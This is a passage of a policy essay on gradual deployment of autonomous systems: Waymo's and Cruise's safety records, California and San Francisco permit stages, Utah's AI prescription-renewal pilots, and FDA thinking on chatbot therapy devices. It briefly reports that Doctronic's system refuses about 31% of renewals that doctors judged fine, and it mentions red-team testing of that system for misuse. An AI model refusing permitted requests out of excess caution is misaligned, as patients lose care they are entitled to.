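The person responsible for each method reports to a committee of senior leaders, which recommends a decision to Waymo's Safety Board. The board approves the targets before the evaluation begins. It also sets the conditions of a release, including which weather to allow, how gradually to update the fleet, and how many miles the cars may drive in each city. No formula combines the twelve results, and no criterion can formally block a release on its own, although a single event has blocked one in the past.

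Waymo's refusal to combine these measures into one number is reasonable, since nobody knows how to count a cybersecurity flaw and a cyclist's near miss in the same score. A bigger problem is that Favarò and colleagues leave out the targets, so an outsider can learn what Waymo measures but not which results would stop a release. They argue that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure, and Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) also cites the lack of consensus on how to show readiness. This lack of agreement is a good reason not to impose Waymo's targets on other companies, but it is a weak reason for Waymo to keep them private.

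### Positive trust balance

A driverless car has a "positive risk balance" if it is safer than a human driver. No developer can show this with much confidence at launch, so Koopman and Wagner propose a "positive trust balance" instead. Under this approach, the developer tests as much as is feasible, follows sound engineering practice and maintains a strong safety culture. The expected level of safety, judged on that basis, must be acceptable before launch. The developer acknowledges that the true level might be worse, and commits to using feedback from the road to reduce the uncertainty and fix problems.

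Suppose a developer estimates that its cars would have one injury crash per million miles, compared with three for human drivers, but can't rule out a rate of five. Forty cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover 120,000 miles a month. At the rate of five, they would have an injury crash about every 50 days, while a thousand cars would have 15 a month. The developer should therefore start with a small fleet and add cars as the range of plausible rates narrows.

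This approach allows earlier deployment than traditional safety engineering would, in exchange for stricter monitoring. Koopman and Wagner reject the excuse that a developer can launch with low standards because later updates will fix the bugs. But the approach relies on the company to keep its promises about how it will behave after launch, when bad news would cost it more money. Events at Waymo and Cruise have tested whether companies keep such promises.

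### Waymo and the school buses

In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that NHTSA opened an investigation the next month, citing a media report. By late November the Austin school district had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, more than one a week. The Robot Report noted that a student was still in the road during one. The defect, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), was that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would drive on before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm.

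Waymo's low injury rate in Austin gave no evidence of whether this behaviour was safe, and a single child's death from it would hardly have changed the rate.

Waymo's traffic-rule criterion can include success rates per encounter, a leading indicator that could have revealed the problem. Yet a television station and a school district made the problem public. Waymo's staff may have missed the failures, or seen them and judged the rate acceptable. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing the targets. They also don't know how many stopped school buses the cars met, so they can't compare Waymo's rate with that of human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally.

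The attempted repair is more troubling than the original fault because five of the 19 Austin incidents happened after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars in December and said all of them had already received the fix by mid-November. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining further incidents from January 2026.

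On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices and reports it.

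The district had asked Waymo to stop driving while students travel to and from school. NHTSA's Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Pausing for a few hours on school days would have had little downside and would have contained the risk while someone checked whether the fixes were sufficient.

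Waymo restricted its driving more readily in response to two other faults in 2026. After learning that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it told NHTSA that it had tightened its weather limits. It also restricted freeway driving because its cars could enter closed freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA. Waymo did not yet have a permanent fix for either fault, but it thought it had one for the school bus fault. A company most needs an outside check when it believes it has already fixed the problem.

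### Cruise and the missing video

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her, and pinned her until emergency workers arrived. Three weeks later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. One reason it gave was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said the video Cruise first showed DMV officials ended before the car tried to pull over, which Cruise disputed at the time.

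Pulling over after a crash is usually safe. A safety case could easily have listed it as a protection without covering the one situation in which it is dangerous. The crash added only one event to Cruise's record, but it exposed a fault that every car with the same software might share. A regulator that waited for the crash rate to rise would have left cars with that fault on the road.

The company left out video of the worst part of the crash, which also gave officials less reason to believe everything else it had submitted. A regulator gets most of the evidence in a safety case from the company, so honest reporting has to be a condition of every stage.

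California also responded by reducing the cars' autonomy, allowing Cruise to keep testing them only with safety drivers. Cruise later closed its robotaxi business.

### San Francisco's proposed gates and California's actual ones

The *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025), from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), proposes five permitting stages. The county has no power to impose them, but they are a useful example of stages with numerical entry requirements. The last two columns show what a company would need to enter each stage.

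| Stage | Cars per 250,000 residents | Where and when | Top speed | Miles needed | Most stops over 2 minutes, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | 100 | Almost anywhere, at any hour | 65 mph | None | None set |
| Driverless pilot | 50 | Mainly quiet residential areas, evenings | 25 mph | 2 million with a driver | 5,000 |
| Commercial 1 | 100 | Mainly quiet residential areas, evenings | 25 mph | 1 million driverless | 1,670 |
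| Commercial 2 | 500 | Outside the urban core, midday and evenings | 35 mph | 2 million driverless | 250 |
| Commercial 3 | 1,000 | Almost anywhere, at any hour | 65 mph | 5 million driverless | 125 |

Other limits cover longer stops, cars that staff have to retrieve, and cars that obstruct emergency workers. At every stage, injuries, deaths and damage-only crashes must stay below the national rates for human drivers. If a company misses a threshold, the regulator may put it on provisional status or move it back a stage.

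SFCTA tested the gates on a simulated company called Omicron. In its first quarter without drivers, Omicron had one damage-only crash in about 309,000 miles, or 3.2 per million, and failed because the limit is 1.32. Yet a fleet whose true crash rate equals the limit would have at least one such crash over that distance about a third of the time, and a fleet with twice that rate would have none 44% of the time. SFCTA calls its approach "risk management" rather than "proof-of-safety", which is fair. After one crash, it is sensible to give a company provisional status but not to revoke its permit.

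The leading indicators are much more precise than the crash rate. Omicron had 63 stops of over two minutes in the same quarter, which puts its true rate between about 157 and 261 per million miles. The same method puts its crash rate between 0.08 and 18 per million miles. But long stops mainly measure how often the cars block traffic, and SFCTA offers no evidence that they predict injuries. In the simulation, the limit on these stops alone delayed Omicron's final stage by 18 months.

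The injury limit also needs revision. SFCTA uses the national average of 0.75 injuries per million miles as a placeholder and says that local rates might be better. Waymo's cars in Los Angeles would exceed this limit, with 0.86 injury crashes per million miles, although their rate is 65% below the local human benchmark. None of the metrics covers traffic violations, so a company could pass every gate even if its cars illegally drove past stopped school buses.

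California changed its autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes three steps: testing with a safety driver, driverless testing, and commercial deployment. A company must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase before moving on and submit a description of its safety case with each application. The state has also expanded its data reporting to cover system failures, immobilised cars and hard braking. Police can now issue a notice to the company when a driverless car commits a moving violation, which would include illegally passing a school bus.

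Over 50,000 miles, a fleet ten times as dangerous as the average American driver would have a 69% chance of injuring nobody. Over SFCTA's million driverless miles, that chance would be below 0.1%. California's mileage requirement can screen out a car that barely works, but the decision to remove the driver rests almost entirely on the safety case.

The state has better tools for widening and narrowing a permit. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company that wants new areas, new types of road, different hours or much higher speeds to submit an updated safety case and complete 25,000 test miles. The DMV can cut the fleet, the area or the hours, or require a person in the car again. It can suspend a permit immediately if the company misrepresents safety information.

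Companies that carry passengers also need permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which has its own four permit levels, based on whether the vehicle has a driver and whether passengers pay a fare. In *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), Waymo asked the commission to approve a new passenger safety plan to go with its wider operating limits.

SFCTA proposes numbers but doesn't include a safety case. California does require one, but with hardly any numbers. A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring a safety case before each new stage, capping the fleet size while the uncertainty is large, and deciding in advance which results would send the company back a stage.

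### Whether a company can write the case to fit its conclusion

The people who write a safety case usually work for a company that wants to launch the system. They choose which claims, evidence and doubts to include, and a long document can make a weak argument look thorough. California's standard doesn't help much, because the rules don't define "unreasonable risk" (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

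One reply is independent review. At Waymo, the team that wrote the safety case was separate from the people who developed and ran the safety methods, and another internal reviewer checked it for bias. This should catch honest mistakes, but it protects less against commercial pressure because all of these people work within Waymo. California's DMV may consult outside experts when it reviews a safety case, but it doesn't have to.

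Indicators that can prove the company wrong are a better safeguard, provided that the company commits before launch to a threshold for each one and to what it will do if the threshold is crossed. Otherwise it can explain away each bad result. Someone outside the company must also be able to observe the events being counted. Schools, police and bystanders can see a car pass a school bus, but the only record of a near miss may be in the car's own sensor data. California's DMV can demand sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision or system failure during testing, so it can check at least some of what a company reports.

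Even honestly reported indicators test only the doubts that somebody thought to list. If Cruise's engineers had never considered a person trapped under the car, they would have had no reason to track how the car behaved in that situation. Crash reports can reveal failures nobody anticipated, but only after someone has been hurt.

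## Reviewer agreement as the test: Utah's prescription pilots

Utah's prescription renewal pilots reduce supervision of the AI system when doctors keep agreeing with its decisions. Because a doctor can judge every decision before the patient receives the drug, a company that renews prescriptions can get evidence much faster than a driverless car company, which has to learn from crashes, near misses and complaints.

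Hospitals already train doctors this way. A newly qualified doctor proposes a treatment, a senior doctor checks it, and the checks become lighter as the senior doctor finds less to correct. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, lists a "digital residency" as one way the state might eventually license AI systems.

Having a doctor review each renewal protects patients while the evidence accumulates, which nobody could do on Waymo's driverless miles. It also produces a verdict on every decision, so 250 renewals yield 250 verdicts even if no patient is injured. A reviewer can catch a mistake that would have done no harm this time, such as missing a drug interaction that the patient would have tolerated. Renewals are repetitive, so reviewers see the same kind of decision many times. If doctors would have made the same choice in nearly every case, patients seem to lose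 little when doctors stop making it.

The analogy is weaker on prior evidence of competence. A trainee's medical degree and years of exam results are some evidence of competence on cases the supervisor will never see, whereas Doctronic started with a study of urgent-care visits, which did not test renewals. A fault in the software can also affect everyone who uses it, while a trainee's blind spot affects only that trainee's patients.

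### What the Doctronic agreement requires

The agreement covers drugs from melatonin to treatments for heart failure and Alzheimer's disease, but no injectable drugs. The system has to ask about side effects and other medicines, and check the patient's allergies, symptoms and the condition the drug treats.

A case goes to a Utah-licensed doctor if it falls outside the guidelines, looks complicated or contains conflicting information. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it back to a Doctronic doctor. Patients can get only a limited number of renewals before they have to see a clinician, but the agreement doesn't specify the number.

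Each month Doctronic must report how many requests the system approved and refused, and how often doctors agreed with each kind of decision. The separation is sensible because a wrong approval can injure someone, while a wrong refusal usually takes a few minutes of a doctor's time. The company must also pass on complaints, a random sample of redacted cases, and any harm "of which Participant becomes aware". About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received two monthly reports and had agreed that the reports could focus on core safety measures at first.

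In phase one, the agreement requires Doctronic to measure the approval rate, agreement with doctors, and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and phase three adds satisfaction and speed. None of these measures has a pass mark, even though the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says a clinical tool ordinarily "has to meet a numeric agreement rate" before it moves to lighter monitoring. The office can still refuse to approve phase two, and judging the results as a whole lets it consider how serious each error was. But without a number set in advance, the office can also more easily decide afterwards that the results were good enough, whatever they were.

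Published accounts differ on when phase one ends. MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The original agreement instead set a total of 250 patients. The office has since amended it so that each medication group advances separately after 250 prescriptions, which matches the press account.

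The amendment is an improvement because vitamin D renewals can no longer help a heart drug advance. If the groups match the nine classes in the drug list, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list has advanced. But the classes are still broad. Aspirin is in the same class as apixaban and rivaroxaban, two much riskier blood thinners, so 250 renewals that were nearly all aspirin could allow the other two to advance. The new rule also counts prescriptions instead of patients, and 250 prescriptions may represent far fewer than 250 people. In *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription.

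Under the agreement, doctors still review every renewal in phase two, and sampling begins only in phase three. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the first two phases as the agreement does, and the contract changes that the office has listed don't affect the review schedule. Fierce Healthcare also reported that Doctronic would check 10% of cases in phase two, but that figure probably belongs to phase three.

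### Pass marks in the later pilots

The state was stricter with Legion Health, whose system renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. Utah also recently began letting a system from Nolla Health start treatment for acne. The table compares the three pilots.

| Pilot | Doctor reviews before issue | Doctor reviews after issue | Later checks | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
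| Doctronic | First 250 patients (now 250 prescriptions per medication group) | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month | No figure |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random monthly sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | 500 patients, reviewed daily | Weekly sample | None reported |

Legion's thresholds allow at most 4 disagreements in the first 250 requests and 9 in the next 1,000. A system that doctors would agree with 97% of the time in the long run would have about a 13% chance of passing the first gate by luck and practically no chance of passing the second. The second gate is therefore more reliable, but by the time a system fails it, the prescriptions have already gone to pharmacies.

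The thresholds count all disagreements equally, so a system that missed four pregnancies would pass the first stage, while one with five disagreements over the wording of a note would fail. A single dangerous error should stop a system from advancing, whatever its agreement rate.

Legion is also more restricted. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, it can't renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and it must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that urgent cases should reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours. If a business day has eight hours, that is three working days, which seems far too slow for someone who has mentioned suicide.

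Nolla's system diagnoses acne and chooses the treatment, which is harder than renewing a drug a doctor has chosen. Even so, doctors will review only its first 100 patients in advance. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that, according to the company, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier use. That rate would fall short of Legion's first gate. The best defence of this arrangement is that the stakes are low, since the system can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin and doesn't handle severe acne.

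### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from Doctronic's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. One doctor or the other found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. When the system declined to renew and passed a case to a doctor for clinical reasons, the doctor agreed 69% of the time and thought it too cautious the other 31%.

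The next table applies these rates to 1,000 requests, assuming that the system declined all 280 for clinical reasons.

| System's decision | Requests | First doctor agreed | First doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew the prescription | 720 | 655 | 65 |
| Pass the case to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87 |

On these assumptions, the system and the first doctor agreed on about 85% of all requests. A program that approved every request would have agreed with the doctors on about 74%. The system can therefore identify, to some extent, which requests doctors would approve.

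The precision of the agreement figures depends on how many cases doctors reviewed. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but gives no count, and neither do the state's slides for the medical board. If doctors reviewed 100 recommended renewals, the 95% confidence interval around 91% agreement would run from about 84% to 96%. With 1,000, it would run from about 89% to 93%. Neither sample would be large enough to rule out a rare but serious error.

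Doctronic would have failed Legion's first gate. At 91% agreement, doctors would question 22 or 23 of 250 renewals, and Legion's limit is 4. Even the two-doctor figure of 97% is too low. The comparison is a little unfair because Doctronic's reviewers asked for more information and did not necessarily think the renewal was wrong. Legion may count such requests differently. Still, Utah has accepted a strict standard for Legion's renewals, while there is no published standard for Doctronic's.

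The system's caution lowers its overall agreement rate without making it more dangerous. The State of Utah described the caution as good in its presentation to the medical board, and I agree as far as safety is concerned. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would spare some patients an unnecessary wait, but the 91% figure would not cover the additional approvals. They would come from doubtful cases that the system does not approve now, where mistakes are probably more common.

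### Why a second doctor can only raise the figure

Doctronic sent a case to a second doctor only if the first had questioned the renewal. Let *a* be the share of renewals that the first doctor accepts, and *b* the share of the remainder that the second doctor accepts. The share accepted by at least one of them is

a + (1 − a) × b

The second term can't be negative, so the combined figure is always at least *a*. If *a* is 91% and *b* is two thirds, the combined figure is 97%. The second doctor can overturn the first doctor's objections but doesn't review the 91% that the first doctor accepted.

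Suppose there are 100 renewals and the second doctor is exactly as strict as the first, so each would question 9 of them. They would both question 3, because the second doctor upheld a third of the first doctor's objections. The second doctor would also question 6 that the first approved, but nobody would find out. With the same software and the same doctors, the agreement rate is 97% if one approval is enough and 85% if both doctors have to approve.

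A third doctor who also accepted two thirds of the remaining cases would raise agreement to 99%, above Legion's first threshold, without any improvement in the system.

It is still reasonable to ask for a second opinion, which helps show which of the first doctor's objections were sound. Doctors differ in how much information they want, and some of the first doctor's requests may have been unnecessary. But it is a mistake to count overturned objections as agreement without also checking the approvals for errors.

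The State of Utah told the board that reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. This is plausible, but that level of agreement is easy to reach when the right answer is nearly always yes, and the few cases in which the answer is no are the ones that matter. In the example above, the two doctors agree on 88 of the 100 renewals (they both accept 85 and both question 3), while the system and the first doctor agree on 91. A program that approved all 100 would also agree with the first doctor on 91.

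A better design would mix some approved cases in with the questioned ones without telling the second doctor which were which. If 910 of 1,000 renewals passed the first review and the second doctor questioned 7 of a random 100 of those, about 64 of the 910 approvals would be questionable. A third doctor could then judge how serious they were.

Doctronic has rated the seriousness of the disagreements using a published scale, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in the spring that none was worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". These ratings are more useful than the agreement rate because they separate dangerous mistakes from trivial ones. But like the agreement rate, they leave out any mistake that the first doctor missed. Doctronic also employs or contracts the reviewing doctors, and it benefits if they agree with its system. Even honest reviewers may give the system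 the benefit of the doubt or get tired of checking.

### Mistakes that the doctor and the system share

The doctors used the information the system had gathered to judge whether each renewal was appropriate. If that information is wrong or incomplete, the doctors and the system can make the same mistake.

A doctor who reads the same answers as the system may miss the same problem. For example, the kidneys of a patient who takes lisinopril could begin to fail without causing symptoms, and she could tell the system that she feels fine and has had no recent tests. If the system and the doctor both approve her renewal, the case counts as evidence that the system works. Drug Topics (2026) raises a similar problem with blood pressure, which a pharmacist can measure but Doctronic's system can't.

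This is close to the Utah Medical Board's main objection, that a renewal is an occasion to reassess the patient. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They added that several medical professionals had reviewed it before launch, that the board's role was advisory, and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. They invited the board to look at the data and help evaluate future proposals.

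The reply is a good argument against stopping phase one, in which the worst errors reach patients only if a doctor misses them. It is a much weaker argument for phase two. A doctor who sees only the system's notes isn't doing the reassessment that the board described, so that doctor's agreement can't show that the reassessment is unnecessary. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, also wrote to the board in June, urging it to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

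### The May memorandum

Two weeks after the board's letter, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's health record. That record can contain kidney test results, blood pressure readings and hospital notes, while Surescripts mainly shows which drugs a patient has received.

The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the record or arrange a free video appointment, requiring it to offer both but letting patients decline, or changing nothing. It chose the second option and required Doctronic to record why patients decline. Its main reason was that ordinary renewals are often based on no better information. Covering doctors work through queues of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without a doctor's approval. A strict requirement would also exclude some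 of the patients with the worst access to care, as about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

The office acknowledged the weakness of this comparison. A pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face, and an emergency doctor can examine her. Past records are also most useful for long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's system mostly deals with.

The office also argued, less convincingly, that a mandatory record would add only modest protection because the drug list already left out the drugs for which records matter most. The list still includes metformin and statins, and the office's own examples of useful test results include kidney tests for metformin and liver tests for statins. The same memorandum also recommends laboratory results for two other kinds of drug that had remained on the list.

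These recommendations were the most concrete safety changes proposed in the pilot's first months. The office proposed removing flecainide and similar heart rhythm drugs from the pilot. Before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the system would have to ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned operations, and refer any "yes" to a doctor. The first renewal would last 30 days. A doctor would see the patient at about day 90 and review the case twice a year after that, with current test results on file. Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would see a doctor at day 60 and then every three months. Those on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

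The office has since confirmed that Doctronic's list no longer includes flecainide or butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills. For the other drugs, its slides mention only a "clarification of process".

Members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised the concerns after reading the drug list, and the office worked out the changes with clinical experts. A high agreement rate would not have revealed the problem, because flecainide patients are probably so rare among Doctronic's users that the reviewers might have seen one or two, or none. Expert review can also miss problems, since clinicians had gone through the list before launch and left flecainide on it.

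### Deliberate misuse and responsibility for errors

An outside team also tested whether people could deliberately make the system misbehave. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that the team found potential vulnerabilities, but judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that the system had firm blocks against dispensing controlled substances. Agreement rates contain almost no information about this risk, because most patients in the pilot are presumably trying to renew their own medicine honestly. In phase one, a doctor can also notice a strange conversation before the prescription goes out. After phase one, only the pharmacist can notice in time, and the pharmacist may not see the conversation.

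Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy who sits on the state's healthcare AI advisory group, published an assessment of the pilot in March. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the pilot has meaningful safeguards, but there was limited evidence about the system before launch and no plan for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's results. The state has since published some results and begun an independent review, so the criticism seems to have been fair and partly effective. Mello also warned that patients could lose a useful point of contact with doctors, who use expiring prescriptions to bring people in for other care. The limit on consecutive renewals should help, depending on what it is.

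Mello's other concern was accountability. Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the office proposed removing the malpractice provision and exempting renewals under the pilot from the cap. It now tells the public that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must have insurance or insure themselves. Mello told Marketplace that courts have not worked out how to divide responsibility between the company and the doctor (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026).

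The trainee analogy also depends on who is held responsible for mistakes. A senior doctor who can lose a licence over a trainee's mistakes has a strong reason to check the work carefully. Every Doctronic renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, but under the agreement the state will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. In its public explanation, the office describes the licensing standards for these doctors as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with that clause. Patients can still sue, so the doctors and the company have some reason to be careful.

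### Where the pilots stood in late 2026

Seven months into the pilot, Doctronic was still in phase one and the independent review had begun, according to Fierce Healthcare. The state's slides describe part of this review as validating the data that Doctronic reports. Checking the 91% figure would be useful, but it would not reveal mistakes that the reviewing doctors missed. To find those, independent doctors would have to reread a sample of approved renewals, preferably with the patients' full records.

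Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office treats both an extension and the move to phase two as needing its approval. Public accounts up to early October record neither and contain no findings from the independent review.

The state has continued to add pilots. ASCO AI in Oncology reported that a third company, August AI, has permission to renew prescriptions but had not started by early October. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the state's experiment. The state also asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

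## Trials first, or early use where the existing service is poor

Utah let Doctronic's system start renewing prescriptions without a controlled trial of renewals. Many doctors and consumer advocates would require a trial and a regulator's review before an AI system acts alone. Others reply that waiting also harms people, especially those who can't see a doctor now. Much of this dispute is about what to compare the system with.

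### Why the control group matters

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including some software, before companies may sell them. Trials of mental health devices typically randomise patients because so many people in these studies improve on a placebo, according to the FDA briefing paper *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). People often enrol when they feel worst, and some would recover anyway, so a company's report that its users felt better after eight weeks is, on its own, very weak evidence that its device works.

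A randomised trial assigns patients at random to either the device or a control group. The control group may get a sham app that has the same look and reminders and takes as much of the patient's time, but contains no therapy. Suppose that patients who use a therapy chatbot improve by 7 points on a depression questionnaire. That result could look excellent or slightly disappointing, depending on how much the control group improves.

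| Control group | Its improvement | Chatbot's advantage | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients on a waiting list | 3 points | 4 points | Whether the chatbot is better than waiting |
| Patients using a sham app | 5 points | 2 points | Whether the therapy itself helps |
| Patients seeing a therapist | 8 points | −1 point | Whether the chatbot is as good as a therapist |

The last row is relevant to a patient who could see a therapist next week, while the first row is more relevant to someone facing a six-month wait. The first row may overstate the chatbot's benefit, though, because people on a waiting list sometimes put off looking for other help.

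### What the FDA's advisers asked for

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about a hypothetical large-language-model chatbot that would be prescribed to adults with major depression who aren't in therapy. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) gives the members' answers.

Members liked the prospect of shorter waits and wider access, but before approval they wanted trials that compared the chatbot with a stronger control than a waiting list and excluded as few patients as possible. Excluding few patients matters because researchers often keep suicidal patients out of depression trials, and a chatbot could harm those patients most. Members also wanted to know whether patients cope better in daily life, and how often the chatbot misses an emergency.

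They recommended graduated autonomy within a trial, beginning with clinicians overseeing the chatbot. When researchers at Dartmouth tested their therapy chatbot Therabot, which reduced symptoms of depression, staff read every message and stepped in when necessary. Such a trial tests the chatbot together with its supervisors, much as a road test with a safety driver does. It can justify supervised use, but use without staff reading the messages would still need to be tested.

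The committee wanted post-approval checks for declining performance as the software changes, overuse by patients, and uses beyond the approved one. Patients and clinicians would also need a clear way to report harm.

The FDA then asked about versions with less human involvement. Members would consider a chatbot available without a prescription only for people with mild depression who already had a diagnosis, and only if the evidence was as strong as for supervised use. If the chatbot also made the diagnosis, it would have to agree closely with clinicians, rule out other illnesses, and stop or get help when the diagnosis was uncertain. The company would need extensive data from randomised trials. Members set an even higher standard for a chatbot that diagnosed and treated several mood conditions, and they were very uncomfortable with any unsupervised version for children.

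Some public speakers were stricter. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. Diana Zuckerman of the NCHR, a health research centre, doubted that an understaffed agency could monitor software that keeps changing.

### What the FDA has authorised

The FDA has cleared at least one product in which patients talk to a large language model. UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, gives insulin instructions based on a plan that the patient's clinician specifies, according to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* reports that the language model handles only the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose.

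The clearance went almost unnoticed. The law firm McGuireWoods dates it to 23 December 2025, but UpDoc did not announce it until 25 June 2026. Two weeks before the announcement, the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) still stated that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device.

Therapy chatbots have made less progress with regulators. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a page from an app company, counted 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list in late September and found no generative AI products for mental health conditions. A few other generative products have a "breakthrough" designation, which can speed up a review but doesn't allow the company to sell the device. One is software that drafts radiology reports, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company announcement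 from November.

FDA authorisation also requires less evidence than many people probably assume. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that only 34 of 1,357 authorised AI devices had links to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated just three of them on outcomes such as deaths, illness or hospital readmissions. Most AI devices reach the market because the company shows that they are "substantially equivalent" to something already on sale. Waiting for FDA authorisation is therefore different from waiting for a trial, and anyone who wants a trial first has to ask for one specifically.

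### Licensing an AI system like a clinician

A third group would treat the system more like a new doctor than a device, with an exam, supervised practice and regular reassessment. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published a licensing framework of this kind in 2026. At the FDA's meeting, Patricia Arean, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, suggested a version for therapy chatbots. Assessors would examine the development team, read real or simulated conversations, and keep checking the chatbot once it was in use.

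The FDA took up part of this idea in a discussion paper in August 2026. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes the paper in detail in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Examiners would first give the system an exam of up to ten parts, checking, for instance, whether it identifies emergencies without sending everyone to hospital, whether it recognises when its answers are uncertain, and whether a user can get it to act outside its approved role.

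The company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The paper lists five methods, in rising order of rigour:

1. Run the system on past patients' data.
2. Run it alongside real care, but hide its output from the clinicians.
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its handling of real cases.
5. Run a prospective study, perhaps a randomised trial.

Riskier systems would have to go further down the list. The FDA would judge risk by how independently the system acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. An AI system that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would count as less risky than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if both acted alone.

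Examiners can test an AI system on a thousand emergencies in an afternoon, including ones too rare to study in a trial, and can repeat the exam after each update. The second method on the list also tests the system on real cases without exposing anyone to its mistakes.

But exams predict a doctor's competence partly because people who can pass them usually have other abilities that nobody needs to test. This is less true of AI. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the committee that language models had outperformed physicians on licensing exams, yet failed to detect unanswerable questions and remained highly confident. The exam questions may also have been in a model's training data. Licensing also works partly by deterrence, because a careless doctor can lose their licence. Suspending an AI system would deter only the company behind it.

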